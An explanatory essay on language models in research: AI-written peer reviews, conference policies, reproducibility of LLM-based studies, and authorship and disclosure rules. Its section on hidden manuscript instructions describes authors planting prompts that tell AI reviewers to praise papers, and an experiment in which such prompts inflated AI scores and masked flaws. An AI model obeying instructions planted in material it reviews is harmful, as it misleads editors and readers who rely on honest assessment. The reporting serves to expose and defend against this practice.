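Reviewers with too many papers have a reason to use a language model. ICLR publishes its reviews, so Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, could run it on every review for the 2026 conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement, such as editing, in more than half.

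Pangram estimated its error rate by running the same software on ICLR reviews from 2022, nearly all of which must have been written without a chatbot. The software labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 heavily AI-edited. Even if it mislabelled one human-written review in 10,000 as fully AI-generated, that would account for only about eight of the 15,899 reviews it gave that label.

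These are the company's own figures, and detectors have often done worse in independent tests. The 2022 reviews also can't show how the software classifies a review that began as a person's notes. A reviewer might read the paper carefully, list its faults and ask a model to turn the list into prose. If the software counts such a review as fully AI-generated, the 21% includes some reviews in which a person judged the paper.

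Emi thinks reviewers are letting models judge papers as well as word the reviews, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. If a model had changed only the wording, one would expect the scores to stay the same. The pattern is suggestive, but hurried reviewers might be both more generous and more likely to use a model. ICLR ran its own two detectors on every review, but its account of the review process doesn't include a total that could confirm Pangram's.

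A later count from ICML used a more reliable method but covers much less. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. People couldn't see it, but a language model given the file would read it. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. There are over 14 billion possible pairs, so a person is very unlikely to use the right one by accident.

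The organisers found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. They checked each case by hand and estimated a one in 10,000 chance of any false accusation. But the method misses anyone who rewrites the model's output or removes the instruction, and news of it was circulating for most of the review period. The count also leaves out reviewers who had permission to use a model. So the 1% is a minimum for careless rule-breaking, and it doesn't contradict Pangram's 21%.

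### What can go wrong with an AI-written review

When a reviewer uploads a confidential manuscript to a public chatbot, the company behind it may store the text or train on it, depending on the service and its settings. A reviewer can avoid most of this risk by running an open-weight model on their own computer.

Keeping the manuscript private doesn't ensure that reviewers read it. An editor asks for an expert's opinion, so a reviewer who submits a model's assessment under their own name misrepresents whose opinion it is, even if the assessment is excellent. The editor also can't easily judge the assessment's quality. Emi relays an argument by the economist Alex Imas that checking an AI-written review takes as much work as reviewing the paper.

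Several reviewers may also use the same model and miss the same flaws. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40% chance of overlooking a mistake. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If all three paste in the output of one model that fails in the same way each time, the chance is 40%. Real cases will fall in between, since people also tend to miss the same difficult errors and a model's answers vary.

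ICLR papers get about four reviews each. If 21% of reviews are AI-generated and spread at random across papers, about one paper in five has at least two of them. An editor may take agreement between these reviews as confirmation, even though they may be closer to a single opinion than to independent ones.

### Evidence that models can improve reviews

Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet commented on reviews. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions and flagged rude remarks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

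The trial is good evidence that a model can make a review clearer, but weaker evidence about catching bad papers, because the system was designed not to suggest new criticisms. Papers with at least one review selected for comments were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

AAAI went further for its 2026 conference and added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The system could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It cost less than a dollar per paper, gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

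To test the review system, the team used a model to plant 783 errors in published papers, then had another model judge whether the system's reviews mentioned them. The full system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%). The test didn't count false alarms, so a system that listed every conceivable objection would have scored well.

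Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for finding technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and put more undue emphasis on minor issues. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond, but the answers are decent evidence for using both kinds of review.

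The newest comparison favours AI much more strongly. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took 124 draft papers and 134 reviews of them by well-paid experts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which were AI-written. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

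An AI judge may prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. A bigger limitation is that the experts were helping colleagues improve a draft, not deciding whether a journal should publish it. Two other studies that King and Worthington cite had conflicting results. Human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. Differences in models and prompts could explain much of the conflict.

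A good model with careful instructions now seems likely to find many errors in a manuscript that busy reviewers miss. But like a human reviewer, it has trouble detecting invented data when the paper is consistent. *BadScientist* (2025) describes AI reviewers giving favourable scores to fabricated papers.

### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

Authors who suspect that a language model will review their paper can try to influence the review. In July 2025, journalists found 17 preprints on arXiv with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives the user's request and the paper as one stretch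 of text and may follow instructions in either.

One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. The comparison with ICML supports Lin. A request for two random phrases exposes such reviewers just as well without affecting the verdict, so an author who only wanted to set a trap had no need to ask for praise.

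In October 2026, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published a paper that still contained instructions to an AI reviewer. Jones's *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (2026) reports that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, pointed out the instructions on LinkedIn. By 19 November the publisher, Taylor & Francis, had investigated and retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed adding the text to a revised manuscript.

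The case shows that nobody removed the instructions during review, editing or typesetting. It doesn't show that they worked, or even that a model reviewed the paper. Such instructions can be easy to find. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who looks for errors in published research, found a similar instruction in a different preprint by searching the file for the word "ignore". The journal version of that paper didn't contain it.

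Tomorrow's Publisher reports on a simulated experiment, published in *JAMA Network Open*, in which hidden instructions in medical papers raised the scores that three AI systems gave them. In some conditions, recommendations to accept went from none to nearly all. The systems also became worse at finding scientific flaws, and stricter instructions to the models didn't reliably prevent this. A human reviewer who read the paper would not be affected, so the danger is greatest where reviewers paste in a model's verdict without reading the paper.

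Some rules now address the practice by name. Guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

### Rules on AI reviewing, and how conferences enforced them

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that many publishers ban AI in peer review, as NIH does in its grant reviews, though Lin describes publishers' policies as inconsistent. Conference policies also vary, sometimes within one event.

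| Conference | What reviewers could do with a language model in 2026 |
|---|---|
| ICLR | Use one if they disclosed it and took responsibility, though having it write the whole review could breach the code of ethics |
| ICML, strict policy | Nothing, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers |
| ICML, permissive policy | Ask questions about the paper, find related work and polish the review, using a service that doesn't train on the text |
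| NeurIPS, main track | Background research, without uploading the paper to a chatbot |
| NeurIPS, Evaluations & Datasets track | Nothing |

ICML let authors insist on the strict policy, and assigned it only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could ask a model to explain a concept but not to summarise the paper or list its weaknesses. This limit is sensible because it leaves the judgment to humans, but it is nearly impossible to enforce, since a reviewer can ask a model for a list of weaknesses and rewrite it without anyone knowing.

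ICML therefore acted only against reviewers who had broken a promise not to use a model at all. It deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of the offenders had been reviewing in return for having those papers considered. The evidence against the reviewers was very strong, but the rejections also hurt co-authors who may have known nothing about the model use.

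ICLR was more lenient. It told area chairs, who act as editors, which reviews both of its detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to consider this when identifying low-quality reviews. It removed reviewers from the pool if they repeatedly wrote poor reviews. This seems like a reasonable way to use detectors, because someone who wrote a thoughtful review is unlikely to be penalized if it is wrongly flagged.

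NeurIPS also adopted hidden instructions, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter that he at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. He argued that setting a trap means treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

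The two versions may not be equally reliable. Reviewers found phrases in NeurIPS papers such as "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. One reviewer saw the same instruction in all four of her assigned papers. If NeurIPS relied on one such phrase alone, it would risk accusing honest reviewers. The organisers say they can't discuss the details without making the method less effective.

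A conference can avoid the confidentiality problem by supplying the model itself. NeurIPS is testing this in an experiment that requires consent from both authors and reviewers. For each paper, it randomly assigns a reviewer to work unaided, to use a built-in language model freely or to use it with structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The results should show whether a model helps reviewers who still have to do the job themselves, but the ratings don't measure whether reviewers caught more papers that were wrong.

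## Can research that relies on a language model be reproduced?

Peer reviewers rarely rerun a study, so its reproducibility is tested when someone else tries to get the same result from the same data, code and models. If the hospital team publishes its spreadsheet and ordinary statistical code, another researcher can probably rerun the analysis years later and get the same table. If the team used a language model to sort its 4,000 incident reports, that researcher also needs the model, which may give different answers on each run, have changed since the study, or no longer exist.

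### Why the same request gives different answers

A language model computes a score z_i for every token i that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores. Suppose three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first has a probability of 67% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, this probability approaches 100%, so at temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

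Setting a model's temperature to zero ought to make its output repeatable, but usually it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open-weight model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

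Rounding can cause a model to give different outputs for the same prompt. A computer that keeps only three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4 and stores 1,250. Because each step loses a little, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the sums. The scores the model gives to possible next tokens therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. This rarely matters when one token scores well above the rest, but when two are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the text from that different token.

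When Thinking Machines kept the additions in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. Researchers can use this method only if they control the server software or their provider offers it.

Most studies don't need identical output. If 20 of the 4,000 labels flip between runs, the share of medication errors changes by at most half a percentage point, and the team can measure this variation by running the model several times. Output varies much more on some tasks. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. For two lists from the same model, the share of all listed items that appeared in both averaged between 39% and 96%, depending on the model.

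### Models that change or disappear

A provider can also replace the model behind a name without telling users. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. During the test, the name "deepseek-chat" officially referred to DeepSeek V3.2, but data returned with the responses identified the model as V4 Flash, so it isn't certain which model produced the results. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 releases.

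Using a dated version name helps, but only until the provider retires that version. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,242 biomedical papers from 2022 to early 2026 whose abstracts named at least one of the 50 most used models. The study counted each model in each paper separately and found that 42% had already been retired when the paper came out or were due to be retired within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

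| Model | Papers | Retirement date | Papers from the two years before retirement | Papers from after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None announced | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | 54% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 193 | None (open-weight) | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 172 | 28 October 2025 | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December 2026 | 100% | 0% |
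| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 24 September 2025 | 57% | 43% |

The 42% probably understates the problem. It counts GPT-4o as permanent because OpenAI had not announced a retirement date, and it leaves out papers that mention only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", where readers can't tell which model was used.

The models in Sarkar's study became unavailable even faster. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and tried all fifteen models named in the study again on 17 August. Ten were no longer available, including four of the eight in the main ranking. These were open models that a hosting service had dropped. Someone with enough hardware could in principle still run them, but nobody could repeat the study through the original service.

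Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which allowed a recheck of the analysis without running the models. In the recheck, two reasonable ways of combining repeated measurements gave different results for four of the eight models. Saved outputs let other people check every step after the model answered, but not how the model would handle new data.

### Findings about old models

A study can be reproducible and still describe a model that few people use any more. *When Technology Outruns Science* covers 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. The newest model each one evaluated was a median of 474 days old at publication. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor.

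Most of the delay between a model's release and an article's publication comes before submission, so faster peer review would not remove it. In articles with a known submission date, the median model was 299 days old at submission, and the median article took another 137 days to appear.

Researchers also stop using each model sooner than they used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers and found that each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter period of scientific use. At that rate, a model from 2025 would stay in use less than half as long as one from 2022.

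A finding about a language model doesn't become false when a newer model is released. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study in which AI often gave wrong health advice. By February 2026, critics could point out that its participants had used outdated models, including GPT-4o. But the study attributed the wrong advice mostly to how people asked their questions, which a model with more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix. Queen and Zou retested older findings and similarly found that those about failures of ability went out of date faster than those about patterns of judgment.

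A model's age matters even less when the model is a tool rather than the subject of the study. If a 2024 model labeled the hospital's incident reports correctly, those labels remain correct as the model ages.

### Many possible conclusions from the same texts

A team that labels texts with a language model has to choose the model and write the prompt, and different reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label texts that people had already labelled, with at least five prompts for most tasks, and collected 13 million labels.

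They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions from the human and model labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Averaging the two error rates, 26% and 36%, gives a 31% risk of a wrong conclusion. For the smallest models the risk was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

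On one task, the labels from some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05.

By choosing among the models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and could hide 98% of the real differences. The 94% is less surprising given the number of choices. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations, and 90 unrelated tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. But even with only the seven best models to choose from, the researcher could produce a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses where none existed, and readers of the paper would see just one sensible-looking prompt.

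The 31% is not an estimate of the share of published findings that are wrong. Some conclusions may have changed only because a p-value moved from, say, 0.04 to 0.06, which hardly changes the evidence. About half of the hypotheses just compared texts with and without a keyword. The study also has no human comparison, although two teams of people labelling the same texts would sometimes reach different conclusions too, and Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which people disagreed. The models are also old. The study is still strong evidence that a team shouldn't rely on one model and one prompt without checking them.

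Researchers can limit this kind of freedom by preregistering a study, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. That works poorly when the texts and the model are already available, because a researcher can try every prompt in private and then preregister the one that gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests preregistering the prompt and running it on the next suitable model to be released. The paper tests the idea on two tasks with a known answer, using 11 setups and 20 models. About 73% of the setups that produced a false effect on one model did not produce it on the next.

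Luck may explain much of this in the task that asked models which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. A setup counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so 69% of its false effects would fail to carry over by chance alone. The proposal is still useful because it blocks lucky results as well as biased prompts, but it can't remove a bias that the old and new models share.

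### A false difference from a 90% accurate model

Suppose the hospital team compares 2,000 incident reports from shifts when nurses took a nap with 2,000 from shifts when they didn't. In both groups, 30% of the reports actually describe a medication error, so naps make no difference. The model correctly identifies 90% of these in both groups. However, tired nurses write vaguer reports, and the model wrongly labels more of their reports as medication errors. Its specificity, the share of reports without a medication error that it correctly excludes, is 95% for shifts with naps and 85% for shifts without naps.

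measured rate = true rate × share caught + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

With naps: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%

Without naps: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 37.5%

The team would conclude that naps reduce medication errors by seven percentage points. The result would look very solid, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a million and the model labels 90% of the reports correctly overall. Reproducing the study would give about the same numbers, so it would not reveal the mistake.

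A hand-labelled random sample would reveal the false difference between the groups. Suppose people label 200 reports from each group without seeing the model's answers. For the shifts without naps, they find 60 medication errors where the model found 75, so the model's rate is 7.5 points too high. For the nap shifts, they find 60 where the model found 61, so its rate is 0.5 points too high. Subtracting these excesses from the measured rates gives 30% for both groups.

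This is the same correction as in the earlier example of simulated nurses. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes the general method, prediction-powered inference, and a related one for regression. Free software can do the calculations. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) covers R packages that do so.

The team has to estimate the error separately for each group. If it pooled the two samples, it would subtract the average error of four points from both rates and leave the gap unchanged. The sample also has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If people checked only the reports that looked difficult, they would overestimate the model's errors on the rest.

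The correction makes the result less precise. In this example, the corrected difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, compared with 3 points for the uncorrected one and 9 points for the 400 hand labels alone. The model's 4,000 labels therefore improve precision, but by much less than 4,000 hand labels would.

Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind could reduce false positives to about 5%, but also led researchers to miss many more real differences. With 1,000 human labels, the best approach on average was to use only those labels and ignore the model, but this still gave a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. *Beyond Hard Labels* reports that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of a plain yes or no, can affect how much the correction benefits from the model.

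### Open-weight or closed models

An open-weight model is a set of files that researchers can copy, so anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the same version years later. Researchers can also control the server software and fix the order of the arithmetic. Michaelov and colleagues add that a closed product such as ChatGPT consists of more than a language model. It may include hidden instructions, filters and web search, and outsiders can't tell which part was responsible for an answer. Closed products also rarely reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, which some experiments need.

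Michaelov and colleagues therefore consider closed models unsuitable for most research that tests, compares or explains language models. They accept closed models for showing that something is possible, for producing a solution that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof, and for studying how the products people use affect them.

The usual argument for closed models is that the strongest models are closed, and that a reproducible wrong answer is no better than an irreproducible one. Michaelov and colleagues respond that reported performance isn't a good enough reason to choose a closed model, because hidden components and changing versions make comparisons unreliable. This is a fair objection to relying on a company's benchmark scores, but it is weaker when a team tests the candidates on its own data. If people have labelled 400 incident reports, and a closed model gets 95% right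 while an open one gets 80%, the team has good reason to use the closed one, whatever its hidden components are.

The closed model's advantage may also be tiny. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 31.2% with GPT-4o, compared with 31.5% and 31.6% with the open-weight models Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The gap could be larger for newer models or harder work, but it makes sense to try an open-weight model first and switch only if a hand-labelled sample shows a closed one is clearly better.

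Few biomedical researchers use open-weight models. In Wolfrath and colleagues' data, 78% of model mentions were of closed commercial models and only 12% were of open-weight ones. Wolfrath and colleagues themselves used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, a closed model, to read the abstracts. Convenience is probably a large part of the reason, since running a big model locally takes expensive hardware and some expertise. Renting access to an open-weight model is easier, but Sarkar's experience shows that the rented copy can disappear. Researchers who rent should keep their own copy of the model's files if they can.

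### Agents that rerun published studies

Language models also make checking other people's research much less work. Reproducing 110 social science papers by hand involved 347 researchers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026). Agents can now do much of this work, especially when authors have published their code.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 54 papers, three times each. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, fully reproduced all the papers that used the programming language Python, 75% of those in R and 71% of those in Stata. The figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 25%, 42% and 29% respectively. Much of the difference arose because Claude Code always repaired code that didn't run on a new computer.

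Missing data or code can limit reproduction more than the AI agents' ability does. *Scaling Reproducibility* describes an AI-assisted workflow that fully reproduced 237 of the 251 political science papers (94%) whose data and code were accessible. Across the full sample of 384 papers, the reproduction rate rose from 30% before the journals adopted a data-sharing policy to 80% afterwards.

Agents do much worse when they have to write the code themselves. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had agents try to reproduce 48 social science papers without the original code. The strongest models exactly matched just over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors they produced. In machine learning, the best agent in *RECLAIM* (2026) reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, but no agent reproduced more than 15% of those without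 code.

Failure to reproduce a paper is weaker evidence than success, because the failure may come from the agent rather than the paper. Kohler and colleagues found both agent errors and descriptions too vague to follow. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, a Chinese press report (程, 2026), describes a company's audit of the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. Agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. Some code lacked essential files, and four papers depended on models that providers had already withdrawn. One failure plainly came from the paper, which described a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, although the released version had trained 6.31%.

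*AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams working without AI reproduced 94% of results, teams assisted by ChatGPT 91%, and teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT 37%. The teams without AI also found more major coding errors than the assisted teams. Brodeur and colleagues call 37% a likely lower bound on what AI can do, and the coding agents' results support that.

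*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated checkers on policy research and found that the share of errors they detected rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July 2026, on papers with a single error each. That figure doesn't include false alarms, which the study measured on an earlier model.

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a similar check on 4,452 economics articles with published data and code. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy need not change a paper's conclusion, so the flagged discrepancies are mainly a list of places for people to look.

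Rerunning code also checks only the steps that the code covers. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that human teams fully reproduced 58% of a psychology journal's articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but 28% when they started from the raw data. If the hospital team's published dataset already contains the model's labels, an agent could match every number in the paper, including the false seven-point benefit of naps. To find the mistake, someone would have to label some of the incident reports by hand.

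## What must authors disclose, and do they?

Readers of the hospital team's paper would have no reason to relabel its incident reports by hand unless they knew a language model had labelled them. They can learn this from a disclosure statement, in which authors report which AI tools they used and for what. Most leading journals now require these statements, but very few published papers contain one.

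### What the rules require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that medical journals use as a model for their own rules. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. That section, *Use of AI by Authors*, requires authors who used a language model or image generator to produce any of the submitted work to explain how they used it, in both the cover letter and the paper. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, AI help with writing goes in the acknowledgments, and AI use in collecting data, analysing them or making figures goes in the methods.

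COPE (2023) wants all of this in the methods section or a similar one, including help with writing. Publishers differ further, as the policies quoted by Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, show. Suppose the hospital team wrote its own paper and had a model correct the English:

| Rule | Does the team have to disclose this? | Where? |
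|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Yes | Cover letter and acknowledgments |
| COPE | Yes | Methods or a similar section |
| *Science* | Yes | Cover letter and acknowledgments |
| Nature Portfolio | No | – |

Nature Portfolio exempts changes to wording, grammar and style from disclosure, but only in text that a person wrote. *Science* had the strictest policy on images and did not accept AI-generated ones, whereas ICMJE and COPE ask authors to disclose them. Some journals ask for a separate disclosure section just before the references. Technical University in Zvolen's *Declaration of generative AI in scientific writing* provides a fill-in-the-blank statement for this section and exempts basic tools for checking grammar, spelling and references. Because these rules differ, a team that submits the same paper to a second journal may have to move, expand or delete its statement.

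### Why an AI can't be an author

ICMJE and COPE agree that an AI system can't be an author. Under ICMJE's four conditions for authorship, every author must contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, draft the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the whole work. Accountability includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any doubts about the work's accuracy.

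A language model can arguably do the work described in the first two conditions, but it can't be accountable. If a reader questions a number three years later, the model will have no memory of the study, and its provider may have retired it. COPE adds that an AI system isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Better models wouldn't change this, because the rule doesn't depend on how much a model contributed.

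Not everyone follows the rule. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that a Stanford conference for research by AI agents required authors to list an AI as first author.

A harder case arose on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic posted a paper with its model Claude as the author. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in finite dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The paper constructs an operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no such subspace into itself.

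*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, reports that Anthropic's researchers read the proof, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the formal version, which passed three separate proof checkers. They also confirmed that this version concerns Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s.

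Readers therefore don't need an accountable author to know that the theorem is true, but they may still need one for other reasons. For example, if a mathematician recognises an uncredited idea in the proof, a person has to decide whether the complaint is fair and, if it is, correct the paper. Anthropic can do that, but the byline doesn't name anyone who has promised to.

The American Mathematical Society (AMS) has adopted COPE's statement, as its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains, so the paper could not appear in an AMS journal with its present byline. It isn't obvious who should replace Claude. A strict reading of ICMJE's conditions, which are for medical journals, might leave the paper with no eligible author. Claude can't be accountable, and people who only checked a finished proof and improved its wording may not have contributed enough. Naming those people as authors would give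 readers someone to contact, but it would also suggest that they had found the proof. The best solution is probably to credit the model openly for the mathematics and separately name a person who takes responsibility for the paper.

### How many papers contain a disclosure

He and Bu classified the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. 3,556 journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned authors from using AI for writing, and two allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, raising the share to about 85%.

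The researchers then used the mixture model described earlier to estimate the amount of AI-generated text in 5.2 million abstracts from January 2021 to June 2025. The amount grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. This led He and Bu to conclude that the policies have failed to restrain AI use, but most of the policies weren't meant to restrain it, since 96.8% of the journals that required disclosure allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing. The researchers also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers.

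He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share of AI-generated text was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

He and Bu interpret this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI. But the mixture model estimates a share of text rather than of papers, and a paper with only a few AI-edited sentences still counts as AI-assisted, so there are probably more than 40 AI-assisted papers for each disclosure. On the other hand, the 76 disclosures came from methods and acknowledgments sections, so the search may have missed statements in a separate section before the references, and it couldn't find any that authors made only in a cover letter.

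About two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one (about 70%). If papers were spread evenly across the journals, authors were no more likely to disclose where a policy required it.

Newer counts from medical journals are higher. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed AI use. At JAMA Network journals, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language. These figures cover submissions, not published papers, so they can include disclosures that readers never see.

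Researchers describe their own habits more favourably. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which around a third of researchers said they had never disclosed their AI use when publishing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the low counts, because someone who disclosed AI use in only one paper out of twenty would not be in that third.

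### Why authors keep quiet

One reason is that authors don't know how much AI use requires disclosure. Their word processor may have a built-in language model, and few people record every suggestion they accept. If the last journal they published in exempted language editing, they may not realise that the next one doesn't.

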